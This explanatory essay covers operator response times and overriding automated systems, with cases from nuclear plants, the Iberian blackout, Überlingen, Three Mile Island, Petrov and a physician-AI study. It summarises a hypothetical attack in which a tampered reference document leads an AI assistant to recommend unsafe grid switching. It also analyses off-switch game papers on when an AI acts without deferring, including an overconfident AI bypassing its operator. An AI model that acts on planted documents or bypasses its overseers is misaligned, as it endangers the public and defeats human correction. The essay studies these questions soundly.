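Nuclear engineers have applied this kind of test for decades. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the regulator began examining in 1978 how much time operators need for safety actions and when automatic equipment must act instead. Plants then relied on operators in some fast-moving events. At some reactors, for example, operators had to rearrange the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe broke, and the size of the break determined how much time they had.

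The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984) set minimum response times for designers to assume. If an action had to happen sooner, the designer had to provide automatic protection or change the system rather than rely on the operator. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a later conference paper, describes these criteria as simple rules for early design work, with deliberately cautious margins. The NRC notes that the 1994 edition expected operators to act faster than the times it specified. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how a plant validates and tracks its time limits. Tracking is useful because a new valve or a smaller crew can make an old measurement wrong.

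After a fire, some nuclear plants send staff out of the control room to operate equipment by hand. NUREG-1852 covers how the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges whether they could do this, and it distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews succeed dependably under varying conditions. By this standard, a grid company that films one operator beating a 90-second deadline has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

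The NRC lists many reasons why responding to a real fire takes longer than a demonstration. A door may be locked, or a valve wheel may be stiff. Smoke, noise and breathing equipment slow people down, and the person they need may be at the other end of the site. The NRC also advises against picking the most recently trained crew for the demonstration and letting them prepare in advance.

In 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) convened six experts to estimate how much more time workers need in a real fire than in a rehearsal. In one case, two workers had to protect a cooling system from the effects of a fire, a task assumed to have taken 24 minutes in rehearsal. The experts' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. After a harder case, they agreed that the time available should be at least twice the rehearsal time. The NRC published this factor of 2 as an illustration,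 not a requirement, and the rule it had commissioned the work for never came into force.

Doubling the demonstrated time is a sensible starting point, but the protection it gives depends on how much response times vary. If the demonstration produces the median time of 60 seconds, a factor of 2 gives the grid operators 120 seconds, and 8% of them miss the deadline. With a smaller spread, a log standard deviation of 0.3, only 1% would. The company can't learn the spread from a single demonstration. The NRC admits that when only tens of minutes are available and the task is complex, this kind of pass-or-fail analysis may not be possible.

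### The 30-minute convention

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects that nobody will need to intervene for about 30 minutes after a reactor's safety systems are called on. For faults that develop faster than that, the safety systems should start automatically. ONR cites similar rules from the Western European regulators' association and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

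In a hypothetical cooling fault, an alarm at minute 0 signals that a safety system is needed. Analysts estimate that the crew will need 12 minutes to understand the fault and make a plan. The plant's safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, still may not assume any operator action before minute 30. If the action takes 10 minutes, the crew finishes at minute 40. If the equipment must be running by minute 55 to bring the plant to a safe condition, the design passes, with margins of 18 minutes for diagnosis and planning and 15 minutes for action. If the crew needed 35 minutes to understand the fault and make a plan, the action would start at minute 35 instead.

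The 30-minute figure is a design rule meant to make engineers install automatic systems large enough to cope without operators for a while. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic study of how long operators take. The rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes right after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and do not yet know what has happened.

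The convention limits what a designer may rely on, but operators may still act earlier. They can start a safety system before it starts automatically, or step in if it fails. During that period, they should not be able to switch off a system that is correctly responding to a live demand.

A fixed number can be too cautious. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who may get credit for reacting in far less than 30 minutes because the driver is already engaged in the task, sees the fault clearly and only ever has to stop the crane. The grid operator is also already at her controls, but she has to choose among several possible remedies, some of them harmful, and the convention exists for that kind of diagnosis. A regulator who applied it to her would not let the company count on her in a 90-second emergency. The company would have to automate the response, or run the grid with enough spare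 capacity that losing one line leaves her more time.

### Why reactor shutdown is automatic

Some reactor faults can raise the power dangerously within seconds, before even a quick crew could finish reading the alarms. Reactors therefore have protection systems that compare measurements such as power, pressure and temperature with fixed limits. When a measurement crosses its limit, the system inserts the control rods to stop the chain reaction.

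Engineers accept this so readily partly because of speed, but also because they can specify and test the trigger in advance, as with the protection equipment on the power line. A mistaken shutdown also usually does much less harm than a missed one, since the plant loses some days of output but ends up in a well-understood condition. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so it needs cooling for a long time, and operators have time to contribute to that slower work.

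The case for letting an AI cut power to a city district is weaker, because a mistaken blackout can kill and no single measurement determines which district to choose. So a short deadline is enough to rule out the operator as the safeguard, but it doesn't show that the AI can fill that role.

### How AI changes both sides

An AI that forecasts the overload can add to the time available. If it warns the operator 90 seconds before the line reaches its limit, she has 180 seconds instead of 90, and the share of operators who miss the deadline falls from 21% to 1.4%. The AI can also shorten the time required by preparing remedies while she is still reading the alarm.

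But the operator now has a proposal to check. Suppose the AI recommends cutting off a district and gives no reason she can follow, so that checking raises the median response time from 60 seconds to 90. With a 180-second deadline, 8% of operators are late, compared with 21% before the earlier warning was introduced. If checking raises the median to 120 seconds, the share returns to 21% and the benefit of the earlier warning is lost. Without the earlier warning, the deadline is 90 seconds, so a median of 90 seconds makes half of the operators late. If the spread of response times stays the same, the share who are late depends only on the ratio of the deadline to the median. A supplier who advertises extra warning time should therefore also report how long people take to check the system's recommendations.

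Adelard expects that operators doing this checking may have to recognise faults in the AI as they emerge, as well as faults in the plant. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of false or excessive alerts can overwhelm operators and delay their responses, so a system installed to give earlier warning may also lengthen the time operators take to notice a problem.

An operator can always meet the deadline by approving the proposal without reading it. She would then have an excellent response time without having made a decision. A company that tests its operators should therefore include incorrect proposals and count only the responses in which the operator had enough time to find the error.

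*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes how such an approval could go wrong on a power grid. An attacker tampers with a document that an AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure, and a hurried operator with incomplete information accepts it. Other tools reuse the false information, which delays the repair. The scenario is hypothetical, and the review is qualitative and doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

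### Decisions at machine speed

Thapa and colleagues argue that infrastructure security has long depended on decisions made at a human pace, and that AI systems that use tools and act on their own undermine this assumption. Computers keep getting faster, but better displays and training can reduce the time people need only so far. Even the simplest responses, such as a driver braking, take a few seconds, and responding to an unfamiliar fault takes much longer.

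People cannot approve decisions that must be made within milliseconds, but they can still stop the system after it has begun to misbehave. Thapa and colleagues therefore propose "detection-to-containment latency", roughly the delay between detecting a failure and stopping its spread, as one of the criteria for judging AI in infrastructure. This delay matters more the faster the AI acts. If an operator needs 60 seconds to halt a faulty system, it will send 60 switching commands in that time at one per second, or 600 at ten per second.

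The company can limit what the AI can do in that interval. Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment, with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, ways to reverse an action and human approval for some steps. One such limit would be a cap on switches per minute. But limits also slow the AI down when it is right. In a genuine cascade, the company may need 20 switches in a second, and an approval step brings back the delay it bought the AI to avoid. Limits on the size and reversibility of actions seem more promising here than approval steps, since an engineer can set them months ahead without time pressure.

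### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The investigations describe manual switching and conventional automatic equipment, not AI, but they time events to the second and can be used to check which decisions people had time to make. The main problem was excessive voltage. Operators and power stations control voltage largely through reactive power, a component of alternating-current power that does no useful work but raises the voltage where equipment supplies it and lowers the voltage where equipment absorbs it.

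| Time on 28 April | Event | Was there time for a human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | The Spanish grid company decides not to replace an unavailable generating unit | Yes, hours |
| From about 12:03 | Operators act against oscillations | Yes, minutes |
| Last half hour | They ask for thermal power and a lower flow to Portugal | Yes, but too late for either to take effect |
| About 12:32 | Part of the voltage equipment is still waiting for manual switching | Not enough to finish |
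| 12:32:57 to 12:33:18 | Generators disconnect in a cascade | No |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal separate from the rest of Europe | No |

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation by investigators appointed by the European association of grid companies, describes the slower decisions that preceded the blackout. A generating unit in southern Spain had become unavailable the evening before. Another unit covered for it overnight, and in the morning the Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, ran security checks and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The voltage began to fluctuate noticeably at 10:30. Nobody had to hurry the decisions about replacing the unit, so a lack of time does not explain any faults in them.

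Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate across the network. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol, switching lines on, reducing the flow between the two countries and changing how a direct-current link operated. According to ENTSO-E, this damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within its permitted range. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found the damping close to zero in the periods it analysed and judged the measures relatively ineffective. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which have an interest in how people judge the grid company, paid for this review. The two accounts differ on whether the operators' actions were good, but both indicate that the operators had time to act.

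In the half hour before the collapse at 12:33, Spain's grid operators requested measures that could not take effect in time. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that Red Eléctrica asked for more thermal power stations to help control the voltage, and that the quickest needed about 90 minutes to warm up. To help by 12:33, it would have had to be ordered by about 11:03, an hour before the oscillations. Portugal agreed to a lower flow from 12:45 at the earliest, 12 minutes after the collapse. The operators noticed the problem, diagnosed it, decided what to do and acted, but these measures gave them no effective control because it was already too late for them when the operators began. EPRI points out that the public investigation report did not discuss why hydroelectric plants, which other grids often use against oscillations, stayed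 offline.

Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage, were a faster option. Operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage was low during the oscillations, and had to reconnect them by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) states that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32 and that manual switching took too long for the rest. According to pv magazine, an energy trade publication, operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and noted that the software operators typically use to check the state of a grid runs only every five or ten minutes. Rapid switching can outpace it, so an operator may be relying on results that predate her own last action.

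At 12:32:57 a transformer in the Granada region disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later 727 megawatts were lost in Badajoz, and then another 928 megawatts across five provinces. ENTSO-E places the point of no return after these losses, at about 12:33:18, 21 seconds after the first. If grid operators had the response times of the hypothetical control room, about 2% would have responded by then, and any remedy would have needed more time to work. Digital Substation puts the whole cascade at about 90 seconds, but it began with smaller changes that would have been hard to recognise as the start of a collapse.

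Only automatic equipment could have acted in those 21 seconds, and much of the equipment that did act made things worse. Generators disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage, which removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power and pushed the voltage up further. The Granada transformer disconnected on overvoltage protection while its transmission side was at 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings violated the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when generation falls short, also started but could not stop the collapse. EPRI explains that such schemes can aggravate high voltage. Cutting off a district, as the AI proposes in the invented control room, could therefore have done harm in Spain, however quickly a machine did it.

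ENTSO-E recommends faster automatic voltage control and defence plans that can handle rapid voltage changes. EPRI notes that automatic switching of equipment such as shunt reactors works but is not common in Spain. Both approaches take the decision away from the operator in the final minute and give more of it to the engineers who choose the settings, who have months to check them.

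## Operator override: when the operator rejects the AI's decision

An operator who has enough time must still be able to act on her disagreement with the AI. She can do so in four ways, depending partly on how much of its decision the AI has already carried out.

| Form of override | In the control room | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | She leaves the proposed blackout unconfirmed | An AI that cannot act without her consent |
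| Replace | She shifts generation instead | A remedy of her own and time for it to work |
| Reverse | She reconnects a district the AI has cut off | An action that she can still undo |
| Stop | She removes the AI's access to the switches | A control within reach and a grid that is safe without the AI |

Ignoring the AI's decision is the easiest form of override because the operator only has to do nothing, but it fails when the AI acts unless the operator objects. The other forms need a control that the operator can reach and the system will accept. Pilots have found that some automation resists or blocks such commands.

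Reversing the AI's decision often does not remove all of its effects. The grid company can reconnect the district quickly, but this does not undo the harm to a hospital patient whose ventilator stopped, and it puts the load back on the hot line.

Each form of override also has its own deadline. If shifting generation takes a minute to relieve the line, the operator must order it within the first 30 of her 90 seconds. She can still veto the AI's blackout at second 70, but by then it is too late to shift generation instead.

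### How often the operator is right to disagree

Suppose the question is simply whether to cut off the district, yes or no. The AI is right 95% of the time and the operator 85%. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more or less likely. Over 10,000 decisions, the results are:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 8,075 | 1,425 |
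| AI wrong | 425 | 75 |

The operator and the AI disagree 1,850 times, and the AI is right in 1,425 (77%) of those cases. If the operator used her final authority every time they disagreed, the share of correct decisions would fall from 95% to 85%. So even a competent operator can reduce accuracy by always overriding the AI when she disagrees.

In general, when the AI and the operator disagree, the odds that the AI is right are [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)], where p is the AI's accuracy and q is the operator's. Here the odds are 19 ÷ 5.67, or about 3.35 to 1.

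Information that only the operator has can reverse these odds. If she learns that the hospital's generator is under repair, and such facts turn up ten times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right, the odds fall to 0.335 to 1, and the AI is right in only 25% of such disagreements. The fact has to be new, meaning that her 85% accuracy does not already reflect it. If it is less than 3.35 times as common when the AI is wrong, the AI is still more likely to be right. A vague feeling that the proposal looks odd is probably too weak. Operators could therefore learn to ask themselves, before overriding, whether they know something specific that the AI does not.

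The 77% is also an average over two different kinds of disagreement. Suppose a blackout is the right answer in one case in 20, and the AI and the operator are each equally accurate whichever answer is right. The AI is then right only 15% of the time when it proposes a blackout and the operator objects, but 98% of the time when the operator wants a blackout and the AI advises against it. An AI trained to account for how rare blackouts are would raise fewer false alarms, which would narrow the gap. Still, the gap is a good reason to make it easier to veto a drastic action than to order one.

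The decision also depends on how much harm each error would do. If both answers are equally likely at the outset, the operator should block the blackout whenever a wrong blackout would do more than 3.35 times as much harm as wrongly leaving the district connected.

Errors are seldom fully independent in practice, because the AI and the operator often rely on the same sensors. This weakens the operator's case for overriding the AI. Suppose both are wrong together in 3% of decisions instead of 0.75%, with their overall accuracy unchanged. Only the AI is then right in 12% of decisions and only the operator in 2%, so the AI is right in 86% of disagreements. When a shared sensor is faulty, the AI and the operator mostly agree on the same wrong decision, so the operator does not notice the error and has no reason to override.

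### The off-switch game

A machine that aims to benefit people may have its own reason to let them overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when it does. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action that has value U to a person. The robot does not know U, only how likely each possible value is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

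Acting at once is worth E[U], the probability-weighted average of U's possible values. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Suppose the AI in the control room estimates that the value U of its proposed blackout has an 80% chance of being +10 and a 20% chance of being −30, perhaps because it would cut power to a hospital. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to a rational operator is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she stops the blackout if it would be harmful. Deferring therefore gains 6 over the better of the two alternatives, max(E[U], 0) = 2. Deferring to such an operator is never worse than either alternative, since max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0.

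The whole gain comes from the operator's ability to tell good proposals from bad ones, so her errors reduce it. If she judges both kinds correctly 85% of the time, deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 0.85 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.15 × 30 = 5.9.

The original game has no penalty for waiting, which is unrealistic for an overloaded line. Suppose instead that nothing happens if the operator answers too late, and that 21% of operators are late, as in the earlier example with a 90-second deadline. The value of deferring then falls to 0.79 × 5.9, or about 4.7. If more than 66% are late, it falls below the 2 points for acting at once. With the same response times, this happens when the deadline is shorter than about 49 seconds. An AI designed this way would therefore defer to the operator when the deadline is 90 seconds and act alone when it is 40 seconds.

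Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for an imperfect person, assuming that the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action proceed, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person responds strongly to what is at stake. The second term is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random.

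An overconfident AI is dangerous for the same reason. If the AI is 99% sure that the blackout is good, acting at once is worth 9.6 and deferring to the 85% operator is worth 8.4, so it has reason to bypass her. Bypassing her may be right if the 99% is accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. But if the 99% is itself a mistake, the AI bypasses the operator just when she is needed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people are not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, and warns against models that fail to represent uncertainty. The result does not depend on bell curves or one pattern of human error, since *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary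 beliefs and irrationality and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Making the AI doubt everything wouldn't fix this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants defers more but produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An AI that can cut off any of 50 districts might send the operator so many questions that she has no time for the important one. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay that relaxes the game's assumptions one at a time, gives a similar example of a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug. People also find long, complicated plans harder to judge than single actions, so breaking a plan into small steps improves their answers but multiplies the questions, and an operator with 90 seconds may have time for only one.

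### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. In the control room, the operator knows about the generator and the AI has calculated the power flows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. It finds that the robot should sometimes not give even a perfectly rational person the chance to intervene.

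Their example involves deleting files. A user's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. An AI assistant has code that is either old or modern, also with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
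| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Asking about old code lowers the average because the user, who can't tell old code from modern code, refuses old code when it would work and accepts it when it would fail.

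Garber and colleagues also prove that one side can make the decision alone if it knows everything relevant that the other knows, or if the other can pass on all its information. For the control room, this suggests giving the operator a quick way to tell the AI that the generator is out, in addition to a veto. The AI could then look for another district, whereas a veto alone would not give it the reason for the rejection. But the model assumes free communication and a rational user, and sharing only some of the information can backfire. In some cases, when the person has more information, the AI defers less often under the best policy.

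An operator can also fail to override the AI when she should, even if it asks her first. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect that a shelf is about to collapse. Quickly taking an item from that shelf has an expected value of −840, compared with +430 for a sound shelf. The floor operator cannot see the fault and knows only that 30% of shelves are unsafe, so she estimates the value at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve. Asking her would take time and would not change her answer, so the robot takes the item without asking and topples the stack.

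The failure disappears if the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard and the operator knows this. The question then serves as a warning, and the operator can stop the robot without knowing what is wrong with the shelf. This works only if questions are rare, because an operator who receives a routine request every few minutes learns nothing from the next one.

### Whether an AI should always obey

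In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order and then decides whether to follow it. They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and its "autonomy advantage" as how much better its choices are, on average, than the orders. A robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders, so its autonomy advantage is zero.

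The robot in their model estimates a person's preferences from her orders and does what best fits the estimate. They prove that if its model of her is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains, although her mistakes also slow its learning. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are right.

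The proof assumes that the robot has the correct model of what matters to the person. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the person. Robots whose model left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blind obedience. Robots whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blind obedience. The hospital's generator is an example of a missing feature. If the AI cannot represent backup power, it will treat the operator's refusal to cut off the district as a simple error.

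They propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain its orders should almost always agree with the first order, because some set of preferences will usually justify it. So the robot obeys during a trial period and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would have led to the same action. If they often would not, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders was enough to improve the results of robots with missing features.

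"Should Robots be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience while their models are unreliable. The case for obedience is therefore strongest when nobody has checked the AI's model of what the operator cares about. In an emergency system, most of the trial orders used to check that model would have to come from rehearsals.

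### The Überlingen collision

Collision avoidance in aviation provides some of the best evidence on operators who wrongly override a machine. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). It first announces nearby traffic, and if a collision threatens, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots normally carry out the manoeuvre themselves, so they can override the instruction by flying differently.

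On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger aircraft were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The timeline for the Boeing comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, and the timeline for the Tupolev comes largely from the aviation journalist David Learmount.

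| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS warns the Boeing's crew of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's crew switch off the autopilot and begin to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
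| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew tell the controller that they are descending |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed that the two instructions conflicted. One of them pointed out the equipment's instruction to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They had already begun to descend when the "climb" instruction came, and Learmount suggests that the controller's second order, seven seconds later, may have confirmed their choice.

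The Tupolev crew's choice to follow the controller was understandable, since keeping aircraft apart is the controller's job. But only TCAS had the instructions for both aircraft. The controller could not see them on the radar screen, and the Tupolev's crew didn't know that the Boeing had received the opposite instruction.

The Tupolev's descent would not have been dangerous if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below their shared cruising height when they collided. The collision happened because only one crew followed a coordinated plan. A similar problem could arise on a power grid if an AI coordinates several control rooms and one operator rejects only her part of the plan.

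BFU listed the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre and the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time as immediate causes. It also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while the other rested. International and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so nobody had clearly settled beforehand whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The international pilots' association IFALPA now tells pilots always to follow a TCAS instruction and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

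### How often pilots follow collision-avoidance instructions

Many pilots still do not follow TCAS instructions. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to compare what TCAS instructed with what each aircraft then did. It did so, according to the magazine HindSight, because investigators usually examined pilots' responses only after serious incidents, although anecdotes suggested that many responses were slow or inaccurate. Aircraft transponders transmit each TCAS instruction to the ground, so the analysts did not have to rely on pilots' reports.

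The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reports that the study covered 1,184 instructions lasting at least eight seconds. Eight seconds after the first instruction, 38% of crews were following it correctly, nearly 24% were not following it, and 33% were moving in the opposite direction. For "climb" and "descend", no more than 30% of crews complied correctly, however long the instruction lasted. About half of the pilots failed to reach the required vertical speed, even though the analysts allowed a generous margin, and up to 22% went the wrong way.

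The figures vary slightly between accounts. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, removed duplicates from the data and added a second way of scoring responses. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* gives a total of 1,176 instructions and explains that the second method is less strict when a pilot has to make a large change in vertical speed. The "38% correct" figure therefore depends partly on the threshold the analysts chose for a correct response.

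The study has more serious limits as evidence about override. Radar shows how an aircraft moved but not why, so a pilot who saw the other aircraft and decided to ignore TCAS looks the same as one who misheard the instruction or reacted late. Radar data also arrives with a delay, which matters when rules expect a response within five seconds. Eurocontrol accepts that the study cannot directly show whether the wrong responses made flying less safe. In some cases the wrong responses left much less vertical distance between aircraft, but there were too few of these cases to draw statistically significant conclusions.

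Most of the instructions (64%) were to "level off". TCAS often issues this instruction when an aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned altitude and another is flying just above, and the crew may have been about to level off anyway. Pilots' and controllers' associations recognise that many such instructions are a nuisance, and a pilot who receives several could come to see the next one as unnecessary. This could explain some of the non-compliance, though it does not justify flying in the opposite direction.

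Lack of practice is another likely reason. The sample in *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (Drozdowski, 2020) covered nine million flight hours and averaged one instruction of eight seconds or more per 7,600 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about once a decade.

Earlier research is consistent with this. Fortune (2015) describes a Eurocontrol study of more than 800 flights in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. None of those incidents led to an accident. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the controllers' federation, calls the trend alarming and asks for more regular training. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends technical help, including a function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. With that function, crews who meant to comply would no longer respond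 slowly or in the wrong direction, and pilots would have to override deliberately, by first disconnecting the autopilot.

### Three Mile Island

The pilots at Überlingen had 36 seconds to choose between two instructions. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators wrongly overrode a machine and then had more than two hours to correct the mistake.

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

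About two minutes into the accident, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. The water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure, was rising because water and steam were moving towards the open valve, while the reactor itself was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid filling this tank completely, and they took the rising level to mean that there was too much water in the system. Within a few minutes they had shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction. Part of the core melted before the plant got its cooling back. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling running.

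The operators had a clear reason to override the system but no private information. They relied on a misleading instrument, while the automatic system had started the pumps in response to low pressure, which was the better indicator. Their confidence came from a rule that was sound in normal operation but wrong for this fault. Merely asking them for a reason before the override would not have stopped them.

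A reversible override is safer only if somebody reconsiders it. The operators could have restored full flow at any time, but they kept interpreting new symptoms in light of their first diagnosis. A system can help by continuing to display the condition that triggered the automatic action and how long the override has been in force. A colleague who arrives later and has not yet formed a view may be the most likely to notice that condition.

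### Petrov and the missile alarm

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the warnings.

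Petrov reasoned that a country was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The warning system was new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed an attack. He later said he was far from certain.

He had good reason to doubt the alarm because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is an attack, and the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is only about one in 1,000, because false alarms greatly outnumber true ones. An operator who disbelieves such an alarm is nearly always right, even if the machine is generally much more accurate than she is. The consequences of a wrong retaliation also made caution sensible.

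Petrov's case shows that an operator can contribute knowledge that the designers left out, in his case an idea of what a real attack would look like. People often cite it as proof that a human must be able to overrule a machine in nuclear matters, but it is limited evidence for that because Petrov did not control any missiles. He rejected a report, and others would have had to decide on a launch. He is also famous because he was right, whereas an officer who dismissed a genuine warning would be an argument against human override. We cannot infer from one success how often officers in his position would judge correctly.

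### Physicians and a failing AI

In a controlled experiment, researchers can count the overrides that people fail to make. For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had set its recommendations by hand. Of these, 90% were correct in the first ten cases, 60% in the second ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten.

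Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The others first gave their own answer and could then revise it. Psychologists call the second method "cognitive forcing", and the researchers expected it to help people catch more of the AI's errors.

The physicians answered correctly in 81% of cases in the first block and 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer was an override, and the physicians accepted the wrong recommendation in the other 42% of cases. Physicians who committed to an answer before seeing the recommendation did no better, answering 52% of the last block correctly, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

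Among participants who answered before getting the AI's advice, unaided performance stayed roughly stable throughout the experiment. Once the AI began to fail, it was better than performance with the AI's advice. So some participants identified the sound correctly and then changed their answer to match the AI's wrong one. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI.

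Participants made the opposite error in the first block. They would have scored 90% by always agreeing with the AI, but they scored 81%, so they must have rejected at least one in every eleven correct recommendations. The same people overrode the AI too often when it was good and too rarely when it was bad. Telling them to be more sceptical, or less, would have improved their score in one block and lowered it in another. They lacked a way to tell how well the AI was working. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that it had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

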